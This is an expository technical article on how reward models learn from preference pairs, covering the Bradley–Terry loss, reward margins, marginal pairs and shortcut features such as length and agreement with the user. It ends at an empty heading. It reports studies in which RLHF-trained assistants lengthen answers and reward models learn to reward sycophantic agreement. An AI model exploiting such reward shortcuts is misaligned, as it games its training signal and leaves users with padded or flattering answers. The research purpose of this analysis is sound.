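# Marginal preference pairs in reward-model training and the shortcuts they expose

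## How a reward model learns from preference pairs

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward, which should be higher for better responses. Developers of AI assistants build reward models because nobody can write down a function that measures helpfulness, but most people can pick the better of two responses. A reward model trained on many such picks can score any response, including those no person has read.

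Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The assistant, itself a language model, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty for drifting too far from the original assistant keeps it near the kind of text for which the scores are reasonably trustworthy. The assistant will tend to produce more of whatever the reward model scores highly, whether or not anyone wanted it.

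### From comparisons to a score

The training data consist of *preference pairs*, each of which is a prompt with two responses, one that a judge chose and one that the judge rejected. The judge may be a paid rater, another AI model, or the voters on a question-and-answer site. Comparisons are easier to collect than grades. A rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be confident about which of two answers is better (Zhao, *From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). However, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that two reasonable raters may disagree, or that a rater may reward a wrong answer for its confident tone.

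People strongly prefer some chosen responses and only slightly prefer others. *Preference strength* is how strongly people prefer the chosen response, regardless of how any model scores it. One could measure it by asking raters how much better the chosen response is ("much better", "slightly better"), or by counting how many raters out of a hundred prefer it. Most training discards this information and keeps only which response raters preferred. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes an exception. For its Llama 2 models, Meta added a term to the training objective that required a wider score gap where raters had a stronger preference, but it dropped the term for Llama 3.

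To make a reward model, developers start from a language model that already handles text well. Such a model converts a text into a long list of numbers, its hidden representation, and a final layer normally turns that list into probabilities for the next word. The developers replace the final layer with a *linear head*, which multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the results:

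$$r(x, y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $h_{x,y}$ the hidden representation at the end of the response, and $u$ the list of weights. Training usually adjusts both $u$ and the underlying language model, and makes only one pass through the data because a network this large can start to memorize individual pairs if trained on them repeatedly.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

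Two scores have to become a prediction about which response the judge will choose. The standard way to do this is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still describes it as the dominant practice. Write $y^+$ for the chosen response and $y^-$ for the rejected one. The model's probability that a judge prefers $y^+$ is

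$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The difference inside the brackets is the *reward margin*, the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so a margin of zero gives a probability of one half. Because the probability depends only on the margin, adding 100 to the score of every response to a given prompt doesn't change any prediction. A reward of 3.2 therefore can't be interpreted on its own.

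The loss for one pair is minus the logarithm of that probability, $-\ln \sigma(\text{margin})$. Training averages this over all pairs and changes the weights to bring the average down. Three cases show how it behaves:

- At a margin of 4 the predicted probability of the judge's actual choice is 0.982, and the loss is 0.018.
- At a margin of 0 the probability is 0.5, and the loss is 0.693.
- At a margin of −2, where the model has the pair the wrong way round, the probability is 0.119, and the loss is 2.127.

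So one pair with a reward margin of −2 contributes as much to the total loss as about 117 pairs with a margin of 4. The loss shrinks exponentially as the margin becomes large and positive, and grows roughly linearly as it becomes large and negative. A *well-fitted pair* is a pair with a large positive reward margin, so its loss is close to zero and it has little further influence on training.

Reward margin is easily confused with preference strength because the two should match under the Bradley–Terry formula. If 98 judges in 100 prefer the chosen response, the ideal margin is about 4. If the judges split evenly, it is 0. But the actual margin comes from one trained network, which can score one response far above the other even when people hardly care which they get.

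Much of the research on preference pairs does not use a separate reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), developers train the assistant directly on the pairs. Its *implicit reward* for a response is $\beta \ln \big(\pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, where $\pi$ is the probability that the assistant gives the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that a fixed reference model (normally the assistant before this training) gives it, and $\beta$ is a constant. A response that has become twice as probable has an implicit reward of $\beta \ln 2$. DPO puts these rewards into the same logistic loss, so a finding about how that loss treats different pairs in one setting is often a good guess about the other, but the two can differ. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in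 *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found that implicit rewards fitted the training data about as well as explicit reward models did, but were less accurate on data of a different kind, by 3% on average and 7% at worst. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a problem with three responses in which DPO on a very restricted model ends up favoring the second-best one.

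The usual measure of a reward model is *reward accuracy*, the share of pairs on which it scores the chosen response higher. The formal definition in Razin, Lin and colleagues' *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) also gives half credit for ties. Guessing yields 50% on pairs. Some benchmarks are harder, such as *RewardBench 2* (2025), in most of which the model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing yields 25%. Accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, so pairs with margins of 0.01 and 4 count the same, although their losses differ by a factor of nearly 40.

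### Quality features and shortcut features

A preference label records which response the rater preferred, but not why. In Zhao's example of two answers to a medical question, the chosen answer is cautious and admits uncertainty, while the rejected one is shorter and leaves out a critical caveat. The rater presumably cared about the caveat, but a reward model that simply favored longer answers would fit this pair just as well. The problem gets worse with many such pairs, because training lowers the average loss over the whole dataset. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that if most of the better responses share a trait such as rich detail or a polite tone, the model may give that trait more weight even on prompts where it has no bearing on quality.

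A *quality feature* is a property that makes a response better, such as correctness. A *shortcut feature* is a property that predicts the label in the training data without making the response better. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) formalize this distinction in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*. They split the network's representation of a response into a part that carries the desired traits and a part that carries spurious ones. The ideal reward depends only on the desired traits, but ordinary Bradley–Terry training can use either part as long as it predicts the labels. They use sycophancy as an example. If the chosen responses in the training data mostly agree with the user, the model can learn to reward agreement, and it will then misorder pairs in which the better response disagrees.

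Length is the best-studied shortcut, though a longer answer may be better because it contains more information, as Singhal, Xu and colleagues acknowledge in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). In that case the information makes the answer better, and length is only correlated with it. Padding an answer with empty sentences makes it longer without improving it, but a reward model that relies on length will still raise its score.

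A preference pair is *shortcut-aligned* if a given shortcut points to the better response and *shortcut-opposed* if it points to the worse one. When the shortcut is length, a pair is aligned if the better response is longer, opposed if it is shorter, and neither if the lengths match. The definition refers to the better response rather than the chosen one because raters make mistakes. If a rater picks a wordy wrong answer over a terse right one, the pair is still opposed, but its label rewards the shortcut.

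The benchmark RM-Bench matches correct and incorrect responses across styles, including plainer and shorter versions rewritten by a language model. In its "Easy" pairs, the correct response is longer or more heavily formatted, and in its "Hard" pairs, the incorrect one is. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model on a widely used public dataset. It ordered 87.6% of the Easy pairs correctly but only 42.4% of the Hard ones, which is worse than guessing.

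### How strong the length cue is

Singhal and colleagues measured how often the longer response was chosen in three open datasets. WebGPT contains human-labeled long answers to general questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains dialogues with better and worse replies that a language model was instructed to write. They also trained a reward model on each dataset and measured its accuracy, as well as how closely its scores tracked length among eight answers to the same prompt.

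| Dataset | Longer response chosen | Accuracy of the reward model | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

These figures are from 2023, but Wang and colleagues still cite the range of 56 to 63% as the basic fact about length in preference data. They are struck by the mismatch between the mild imbalance in the data (second column) and the strong correlation in the trained models (last column), which suggests that training amplifies the cue.

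How much of the accuracy came from length? On WebGPT, a rule that always picks the longer response would already get within about six points of the trained model. Singhal and colleagues also discarded pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often, and trained again. Accuracy on WebGPT fell to 52.6%, barely above chance. On Stack it fell only to 61.9%, while the correlation with length all but vanished, so a reward model evidently can learn something else from that data. (Balancing also leaves fewer pairs to learn from, which would cost some accuracy in any case.)

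The effect carries over to the assistant. After reinforcement learning against the WebGPT reward model, average answers grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words), and when the researchers compared only answers of similar length, 2% of the gain in reward remained. WebGPT was the extreme case; on Stack, about half the gain remained. The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for approaching a longer target length. On WebGPT, the resulting assistant beat the original in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for the assistant trained with the real reward model. AI judges made these comparisons and may also favor long answers, so the small gap probably makes the formula look somewhat better than it is.

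Still, a model that used only length would get 37 to 44% of these pairs wrong, so a reward model that orders nearly all of its training pairs correctly must have learned something more. It may have learned quality features or other shortcuts, or memorized the particular pairs, and high accuracy on those pairs does not show which.

Razin and colleagues illustrated this with a small experiment. They took prompts that ask a language model whether it agrees with a statement, and wrote four agreeing responses by hand as the chosen ones and four disagreeing responses as the rejected ones. They then trained both explicit reward models and DPO-style implicit ones on these pairs. Both types ordered every original pair correctly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit reward models still ordered every pair correctly, but the implicit ones got only about 2% right. Models with the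 same accuracy on the original pairs had therefore learned very different things from them.

If a reward model orders nearly all its training pairs correctly, the pairs it has fitted well may reveal little about what it has learned. The obvious alternative is to look at marginal pairs, those that people can barely separate or that the model orders incorrectly or only barely correctly.

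## What makes a preference pair marginal

Researchers call preference pairs "ambiguous", "hard" or "low-margin" for three reasons. People may barely prefer one response to the other. A trained reward model may score the two responses almost equally, or score the rejected one higher. Or the model's prediction may fluctuate during training. These conditions often coincide, but the pairs most useful for finding shortcuts are those where they don't, so it helps to measure each condition separately. A pair is *marginal* if its preference strength is near zero, or if its reward margin (the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's) is near zero or negative. A pair whose prediction fluctuates during training is *unstable*, whatever its final margin.

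### Asking people

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets that measure preference strength differently. In MultiPref, four annotators compare two responses, pick a winner or declare a tie, and mark the winner as significantly or slightly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators score each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a gap of one point as a slight preference and a gap of two or more as a significant one. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead combines several annotators' votes into a "soft label", a number between 0 and 1 that replaces the record of which response won.

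Two annotators who agree on which response is better may still rate the strength of that preference inconsistently, as Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) note in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*. Ratings may also depend on the company that employs the annotators. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), annotators from one vendor, who labeled the multilingual data, chose "slightly better" more often than annotators from a second vendor, who labeled the rest. A possible reason, according to the paper, is that the second vendor trains its annotators to give stronger judgments.

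Chittepu and colleagues propose asking which of two preferences is stronger. If people prefer A to B more strongly than they prefer C to D, then $r(A) - r(B)$ should exceed $r(C) - r(D)$. This approach doesn't require people to agree on what "slightly better" means. However, the main experiments derived these comparisons from AI-generated scores, so it remains unclear how consistently people would answer.

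Votes have a different problem. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, add a noise scale $q$ to the Bradley–Terry formula, which can differ from prompt to prompt:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left(\frac{r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)}{q(x)}\right)$$

A quality gap of 0.5 with $q = 1$ and a gap of 2 with $q = 4$ both give a probability of 0.62. If 62 of 100 annotators pick a response, it may be slightly better on a clear prompt or much better on a confusing one, and we can't tell which from the votes alone.

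Averages also hide split opinion. If two annotators strongly prefer one response and two strongly prefer the other, the average preference strength is zero, the same as for a tie. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators disagreed about the winner in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even after excluding pairs on which everyone declared a tie or had only a slight preference. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators had significant preferences on both sides. Much of this disagreement is missing from the published HelpSteer2 data, which includes only the three annotators who agreed most on each sample, as *HelpSteer2* (2024) explains.

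### Reading margins off trained models

Reward margins are much easier to obtain, since they require only a trained model. A single model's margin may be due to chance, so Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of dialogues labeled for helpfulness and harmlessness. For each pair, the researchers computed the mean and standard deviation of the ten margins. They call the mean "preference strength", although no person rated how strong any preference was.

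About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative mean margin, even though all ten models had trained on them. To check whether the mean margin indicated label quality, the researchers had GPT-4 relabel a validation set. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest means, 54.4% of pairs with means near zero and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest. This seems to be good evidence that strongly negative margins often indicate wrong labels, though GPT-4 and the reward models could share a bias, such as one toward long answers.

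One pair with a near-zero margin comes from a request for help with an outdoor running routine. The chosen response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the rejected one asks what kind of program the user wants. The mean margin across the ten models is 0.0027 and the standard deviation is only 0.22, so the individual margins were also close to zero, rather than large values that canceled out. In general, the standard deviation was lowest for pairs in the middle of the range of mean margins and rose toward both ends. But an ensemble like this can only average away differences due to the order of training, not the effect of a shortcut in the data, which all ten models can learn.

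Margins are similarly informative when a language model compares two responses directly. On each of three preference datasets in *CAMEL* (2026), the accuracy of one such judge rose steadily with the gap between the log-probabilities of its possible verdicts.

### Following a pair through training

The idea of tracking individual examples during training comes from Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, who worked on ordinary classification tasks. After each of $E$ passes through the data (epochs), they recorded the probability $p_e$ that the model assigned to the correct label. For a preference pair, this would be $\sigma(\text{margin})$. They then computed two numbers for each example:

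$$\text{confidence} = \hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e, \qquad \text{variability} = \hat{\sigma} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(p_e - \hat{\mu})^2}$$

Plotting one against the other gives a map of the dataset. Most examples have high confidence and low variability, and Swayamdipta and colleagues call them *easy to learn*. Those with low confidence and low variability are *hard to learn*, and many turned out to have wrong labels. Examples with high variability are *ambiguous*. On a set of commonsense puzzles called WinoGrande, a model trained on only the most ambiguous third scored 87.6% on a related test from a different source, compared with 86.0% for a model trained on everything. (On WinoGrande's own validation questions it did slightly worse, 78.7% against 79.7%.)

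Variability can distinguish pairs that have the same confidence. If one pair has a probability of 0.5 after every epoch and another alternates between 0.9 and 0.1, both have a confidence of 0.5, but their variabilities are 0 and 0.4. A researcher who checked the alternating pair only after an epoch when its probability was 0.9 would find a margin of 2.2 and might take it for a fairly well-fitted pair. Variability can't exceed $\sqrt{\hat{\mu}(1-\hat{\mu})}$, so a pair with a confidence of 0.95 can have a variability of at most 0.22.

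Singhal and colleagues applied the method to reward models, using the raw margin instead of the probability and excluding the first epoch. Most pairs' margins stayed near zero with little variation, so a near-zero margin doesn't imply instability. Reward-model training usually makes only one pass through the data, so the method requires extra epochs or several measurements within that pass.

*Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also plots examples by an average and a spread, but these are the mean and variance of the scores of the different responses to one prompt, not statistics collected during training. With two responses, the variance is the squared margin divided by four, so it ranks pairs in the same order as the size of the margin. The mean adds useful information because two excellent answers can have the same small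 margin as two useless ones, but a higher mean.

Researchers have also scored the difficulty of preference pairs by prompt length, perplexity (how improbable the text is under a model) and the loss on held-out pairs, among other measures listed in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026). They disagree on whether to keep or discard the difficult pairs.

### How margins are distributed, and when they conflict

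Near-zero margins are common. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) measured margins on HH-RLHF, TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) and UltraFeedback (answers to varied prompts, with AI-generated scores). They used both an explicit reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, and the implicit rewards of a small model after DPO. Both kinds of margin clustered around zero on all three datasets.

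Some of the bunching of implicit reward margins near zero may reflect a lack of training. Before DPO begins, the assistant is identical to its reference model, so every implicit reward is zero, and Deng and colleagues trained theirs on only 2,000 pairs. The explicit reward model did not start with every reward at zero, so its near-zero margins are better evidence that many pairs are hard to separate.

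Near-zero and strongly negative pairs also behave differently in training. When Deng and colleagues ran DPO only on pairs with margins near zero, the loss remained high. When they ran it only on strongly negative pairs, the loss fell about as fast as on strongly positive ones. This is plausibly because the two responses in a strongly negative pair differ in features that the model can easily detect, so it only has to learn to weight those features the other way. Near-zero pairs may lack such features. Strongly negative pairs may still be hard to fit in a normal training run, where the more numerous positive pairs would pull the model in the opposite direction.

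Explicit and implicit margins were only weakly correlated. Some pairs with large positive implicit margins had strongly negative explicit ones, and vice versa. But implicit margins from models with 1 and 3 billion parameters agreed closely. Whether a pair has a small margin therefore depends a good deal on the kind of reward one measures.

People who select training data by margin disagree about which pairs to keep. Some keep pairs with large explicit margins because they want clear preferences. Others keep pairs with small implicit margins because they want pairs from which the assistant can still learn. These rules conflict even when the two margins agree. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a pair on which both margins are large, which the explicit rule keeps and the implicit rule drops. When both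 margins are small, the implicit rule keeps the pair and the explicit rule drops it.

In another of their examples, the two margins disagree. The prompt asks for the name of Zulu soldiers and instructs the assistant to write "No answer" if the accompanying text doesn't give one. The text doesn't, but the reward model that labeled the dataset scored an incorrect answer 6.2 points above "No answer". The implicit margin was −5.5, in favor of the correct response. One example is weak evidence, especially since this implicit reward is the average log-probability per token, scaled by a constant, with no reference model. But Huang and colleagues also compared two rules for selecting pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with the labels less often on pairs chosen by the rule that favors such disagreements. A disagreement between the two margins may therefore be a useful warning of a bad label.

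Deng and colleagues, by contrast, used the standard DPO reward, which sums log-ratios over a response's tokens, so length can affect the size of the margin, as Khorasani and colleagues point out. An implicit margin of 3 may therefore mean different things in two papers, or even for two pairs in the same paper.

### Why pairs end up marginal

The simplest reason a pair is marginal is that its two responses are about equally good. Code-Preference-Pairs is a dataset meant to contrast correct code with altered versions, but according to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), the two samples in a pair often differ only in whether they contain inline comments. Some programmers will prefer the version with comments, but few will have a strong preference.

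A small margin can also come from large differences that cancel, since the linear head sums many weighted terms. Suppose correctness adds 1.5 to the score of the chosen response and greater length adds 1.4 to the score of the rejected one. The margin is 0.1, the same as for two nearly identical responses. But this pair is far more informative, because a slightly greater weight on length would reverse the order. People may face a similar trade-off, for instance between a more accurate answer and a more readable one.

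When annotators are split, their average preference is weak even if each of them feels strongly. Zhang and colleagues sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, several of which can apply to one pair. Verbosity was the most common, playing a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones. Format, taste and unclear prompts were also common. In one pair, about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response is 356 words long and the other 53, and neither length is obviously wrong. This complicates the idea of length as a shortcut, because people differ in whether they want the longer answer to a question like this.

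A pair can also be marginal because its label is wrong. Lee and colleagues describe an UltraFeedback prompt that asks who sings a song in the film *Overboard* and requests only a short answer. The response "LaVern Baker" is correct and complete, but it scored 2.75, while a response that named Cher and then went on to another question scored 3.25. A reward model that had learned to score correct answers higher would have a negative margin on this pair because of the labeling error.

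Finally, the model's hidden representation may not capture the difference in content. If one of two proofs contains a subtle error that the representation doesn't encode, no choice of weights in the linear head can use that error to separate them. The margin will then depend on other differences, such as length or layout, and will be close to zero if those are small. People also miss errors. Hallucinations and other mistakes contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2.

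### Preference strength against reward margin

None of these causes can be read off the reward margin alone. Combining it with preference strength narrows them down:

| | Reward margin near zero or negative | Large positive reward margin |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak preference** | Near-tie, or features that cancel | Shortcut, or a judgment that people do not share |
| **Strong preference** | Shortcut-opposed pair, wrong label or missing skill | Correct order, for unknown reasons |

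If people only weakly prefer one response to the other, the "chosen" label is almost arbitrary, so a large negative margin is as suspect as a large positive one.

Large margins on weak preferences seem to be common. Zhang and colleagues tested another Skywork reward model, with 27 billion parameters, on MultiPref. It gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 0.84 on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, and 0.76 on pairs that most annotators called a tie. Both figures use whichever response scored higher, so even random scores would average above 0.5, and comparing the two figures is more informative than reading either alone. The reward models the researchers trained themselves also had similar margins on split pairs and high-agreement pairs, even when trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority vote. A model with large margins on split pairs may have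 learned a shortcut, or it may have learned one group of annotators' preferences and applied them to everyone.

A strong preference with a negative margin is harder to interpret, because a single annotator may have chosen "much better" by mistake. Fresh annotators would help, since they should reverse a wrong label but confirm a correct one that the model's shortcut opposes. Looking at many such pairs together also helps. If the model lacks a skill, its errors should be scattered across long and short responses, but if it relies on length, they should cluster where the better response is shorter. Singhal and colleagues found this kind of clustering, with the model favoring the longer response in the overwhelming majority of pairs with strongly negative margins. They did not measure preference strength, so in some of these pairs the annotator may have been wrong and the longer response may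 have been better.

A reward model can order a strong-preference pair correctly, with a large positive margin, by relying on a shortcut. In one of Wang, Zheng and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a singer's home address. The chosen response refuses in two short sentences, the rejected one supplies an address with some caveats, and the average margin over the ten models is 9.16. A reward model that favored every refusal, or every shorter response, would also have ordered this pair correctly.

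## Why well-fitted pairs cannot show which feature was learned

Many different sets of weights can give a preference pair the same large reward margin. The label doesn't help choose between them because it omits the reason for the preference, a gap that *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* calls "causal ambiguity". In a hypothetical example, Model A's score is 1.0 × quality, and Model B's score is 0.3 × quality + 0.8 × length.

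### Two models with almost the same margin

Quality and length are in arbitrary units here. The margin depends only on the differences in quality and length, each calculated as the chosen response's value minus the rejected one's. In the tie, "chosen" just means the longer response.

| Chosen response is | Quality difference | Length difference | Margin, Model A | Margin, Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
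| Much better, much longer | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Slightly better, shorter | 0.2 | −1 | 0.2 | −0.74 |
| Equally good, longer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Much better, slightly shorter | 2 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Much better, much shorter | 2 | −2 | 2.0 | −1.0 |

The two models score the pair in the top row almost the same, and Model B has the lower loss (0.105 against 0.127). Suppose a researcher knows only that a model puts weight $a$ on quality and weight $b$ on length, and observes a margin of 2.2 on this pair. Then $2a + 2b = 2.2$, so $a + b = 1.1$. Model B satisfies this equation, but so does a model that scores 1.1 × length and ignores quality. More pairs in which the quality difference equals the length difference would give the same equation. The bottom row gives a second equation, $2a - 2b = -1.0$, and solving the two together gives $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.8$.

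Nobody can solve for the weights of a real reward model this way, since it has thousands of features and quality has no unit, but the same limitation applies. The margins of Models A and B differ by 0.7 × the quality difference minus 0.8 × the length difference, which is zero whenever the length difference is 0.875 times the quality difference. A pair cannot separate the two models if quality and length favor the same response by similar amounts. In principle, a pair with a quality difference of 2 and a length difference of 6 would separate them, with margins of 2.0 and 5.4. In practice, both models rank that pair correctly by a comfortable margin, and nobody knows in advance what margin quality alone should produce.

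Reward accuracy distinguishes the models less often than the margins do. Both models rank the "much better, slightly shorter" pair correctly, although Model B does so by only a small margin. Their rankings differ only if the better response is shorter by more than 0.375 times the quality difference.

In the table, Model A has a margin of 0.2 on a near-tie, and Model B has the same margin on a strong preference that length has mostly canceled, so a marginal pair is informative only if we also know how strong the preference is. Some well-fitted pairs are informative too. If a model has a large positive margin on a pair it did not train on, and the better response is much shorter, the model can't be relying on length alone, though it may be relying on another shortcut that favors the shorter response.

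### How fitted pairs lose their influence

Training could in principle remove Model B's dependence on length, but the pairs that Model B already fits contribute little to this. The derivative of a pair's loss with respect to its reward margin $m$ is

$$\frac{d}{dm}\big[-\ln \sigma(m)\big] = -\big(1 - \sigma(m)\big).$$

The factor $1 - \sigma(m)$, called the *gradient weight*, is the probability the model assigns to the judge choosing the other response. In a linear model like A or B, one training step on a pair changes each feature's weight by the learning rate, times the gradient weight, times the difference in that feature. The gradient weight is 0.018 at a margin of 4, 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.88 at a margin of −2. With the same feature differences, one pair at a margin of −2 therefore moves the model about as much as 49 pairs at a margin of 4.

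*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* calls this a form of implicit hard-example mining, because training automatically concentrates on the pairs the model has not yet fitted. The guide says the gradient is largest where the two scores are similar, but the formula gives a still larger gradient for misordered pairs, with an upper limit of 1.

The direction of each step also matters. Model B's gradient weight is 0.10 on the top pair in the table, which is shortcut-aligned, and 0.73 on the bottom pair, which is shortcut-opposed. Ignoring the learning rate, a step on the top pair raises both the quality and length weights by 0.20, while a step on the bottom pair raises the quality weight by 1.46 and lowers the length weight by the same amount. About seven aligned pairs therefore cancel one opposed pair's effect on the length weight. If the dataset had nine aligned pairs for every opposed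 one, the length weight would keep rising, even though Model B already misorders every opposed pair.

Aligned pairs never lower the length weight, and opposed pairs lower it less and less once the model orders them correctly. Suppose training continues until the score is 3 × quality + 1 × length. The top pair then has a margin of 8 and the bottom pair a margin of 4, so both are well fitted and the average loss is close to zero. But each unit of length still adds 1 to the score, so the near-tie in the second row has a margin of 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, and the model prefers the worse response. The two well-fitted pairs don't reveal this error, and neither has much influence left to correct it.

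### Gradient starvation

A shortcut that a network can read easily may also prevent it from learning a harder feature. Length is plausibly easier to read than correctness, because judging correctness means following the argument. Suppose a model has so far learned only length, and scores 2 × length. Its margin on the top pair in the table is 4. Although the pair contains as much information about quality as before, a training step would now raise the quality weight by only 0.036, compared with 1.0 at the start of training, when the margin was 0.

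Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect *gradient starvation* in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They analyzed a network trained on data in which one feature appears in every example of a class and a second appears in only some, and found that the frequent feature slows the learning of the rarer one. Preference data may have a similar structure, since almost any two responses differ in length, but only some differ in, say, whether a calculation is right.

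Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the theory to features of different strength. For a simplified network with a penalty on large weights, they proved that when two features occur together in the training examples, making the stronger one even stronger reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. They illustrate the problem with a chess book that marks the best move in each position with a red arrow. A network that has learned to find the arrow predicts every move in the book. The book still contains everything the network would need to learn chess, but the loss is already zero, so there is no error left for training to correct.

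The main example of a color shortcut uses images of handwritten digits. The task is to tell 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and the color of the image agrees with the label 80% of the time in one half of the training data and 90% in the other. After ordinary training, a network was right on 91.1% of the training images but only 23.7% of the test images, in which color agreed with the label 10% of the time. A network trained on gray images scored 73.0% on the test. Adding a penalty on large outputs, which stops the network from becoming so confident in color that the gradient vanishes, raised test accuracy to 68.4%. The network still used color, but it had also learned the shapes of the digits.

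That result fits the starvation account, though the experiment also has a simpler explanation. The dataset has the wrong label on a quarter of the images, so a digit's shape can predict the label at most 75% of the time, and color is the better predictor. A network with unlimited data and training time would still put weight on color. (The researchers also tuned the penalty using the test data, as they acknowledge, so the 68.4% is optimistic.)

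Starvation is also incomplete whenever the data contain pairs that the shortcut gets wrong. For the model that scores 2 × length, the bottom pair in the table has a margin of −4 and a gradient weight of 0.98, so it would raise the quality weight by almost 2. A few such pairs can teach the model a lot about quality. Whether these pairs eventually remove the model's reliance on length depends on where training ends up, which starvation alone doesn't determine.

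### A theorem about where training ends up

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) address this question for models whose score is a weighted sum of features. They call quality features "causal" and shortcut features "spurious". Their analysis concerns DPO, but it also applies to a linear reward model when the constant $\beta$ is 1 and the reference weights are zero.

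The difficulty is that $\sigma$ is curved, so in general no formula gives the weights that minimize the average loss. Moya and colleagues therefore assume that margins are small and replace the gradient weight with a straight line, $1 - \sigma(z) \approx \tfrac12 - \tfrac{z}{4}$, where $z$ is the margin including the factor $\beta$. The average gradient is then zero when

$$\Sigma\,\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu.$$

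Here $\theta$ is the list of learned weights (relative to the reference model), $\mu$ is the list of average feature differences between chosen and rejected responses, and $\Sigma$ is a table of the average products of every two feature differences. These averages are over the whole population of pairs, so the solution describes what a model would learn from unlimited data.

Their Theorem 4.1 gives two conditions, either of which "generically" leads to a nonzero weight on the spurious features. One is *mean bias*, where chosen responses have more of the shortcut on average than rejected ones. The other is *correlation leakage*, where differences in the shortcut correlate with differences in quality.

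With one quality feature and one shortcut feature, the result fits on a line. Choose the units so that the average squared difference in each feature is 1. Write $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ for the average differences in quality and in the shortcut, and $\rho$ for the average product of the two. Solving the two equations gives the shortcut's weight:

$$\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta} \cdot \frac{\mu_s - \rho\,\mu_c}{1 - \rho^2}$$

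The term with $\mu_s$ is the mean bias and the term with $\rho\mu_c$ is the leakage. If $\rho$ is positive, the leakage term is negative. A positive correlation between length and quality therefore by itself reduces the length weight, because quality already explains part of why chosen responses are longer.

### When the shortcut's weight is zero

Suppose the judges care only about quality, and the average quality difference $\mu_c$ is 0.6. Longer responses tend to be better, with $\rho = 0.5$, but the rest of the variation in length has nothing to do with quality. Chosen responses are then longer by $\mu_s = 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$ on average. Both of the theorem's conditions hold, since $\mu_s$ and $\rho$ are positive. But the formula gives $0.3 - 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0$, so the model puts no weight on length.

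The two terms cancel exactly, making the shortcut's weight zero, whenever the shortcut adds nothing to the prediction once quality is known. One would expect this if judges ignore the shortcut and the model can measure quality accurately. Moya and colleagues allow for a zero weight with the word "generically", but set it aside because randomly chosen values of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ would almost never produce it. Yet they also assume that changing a spurious feature leaves the judges' preferences unchanged. If judges also follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the exact loss, without any small-margin approximation, has its minimum at the correct weights, with zero on the shortcut.

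One of the paper's simulations seems to support this. The researchers gave the model correlated quality and shortcut features, and simulated judges who responded only to quality. The shortcut weights rose above their predicted size, then drifted down, but were still above it after 15,000 training steps. Moya and colleagues attribute this gap to margins that had become too large for the approximation. By the argument above, the shortcut weights should end up close to zero, so it also looks as if the model was still unlearning the shortcut when training stopped.

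### What keeps the reliance in place

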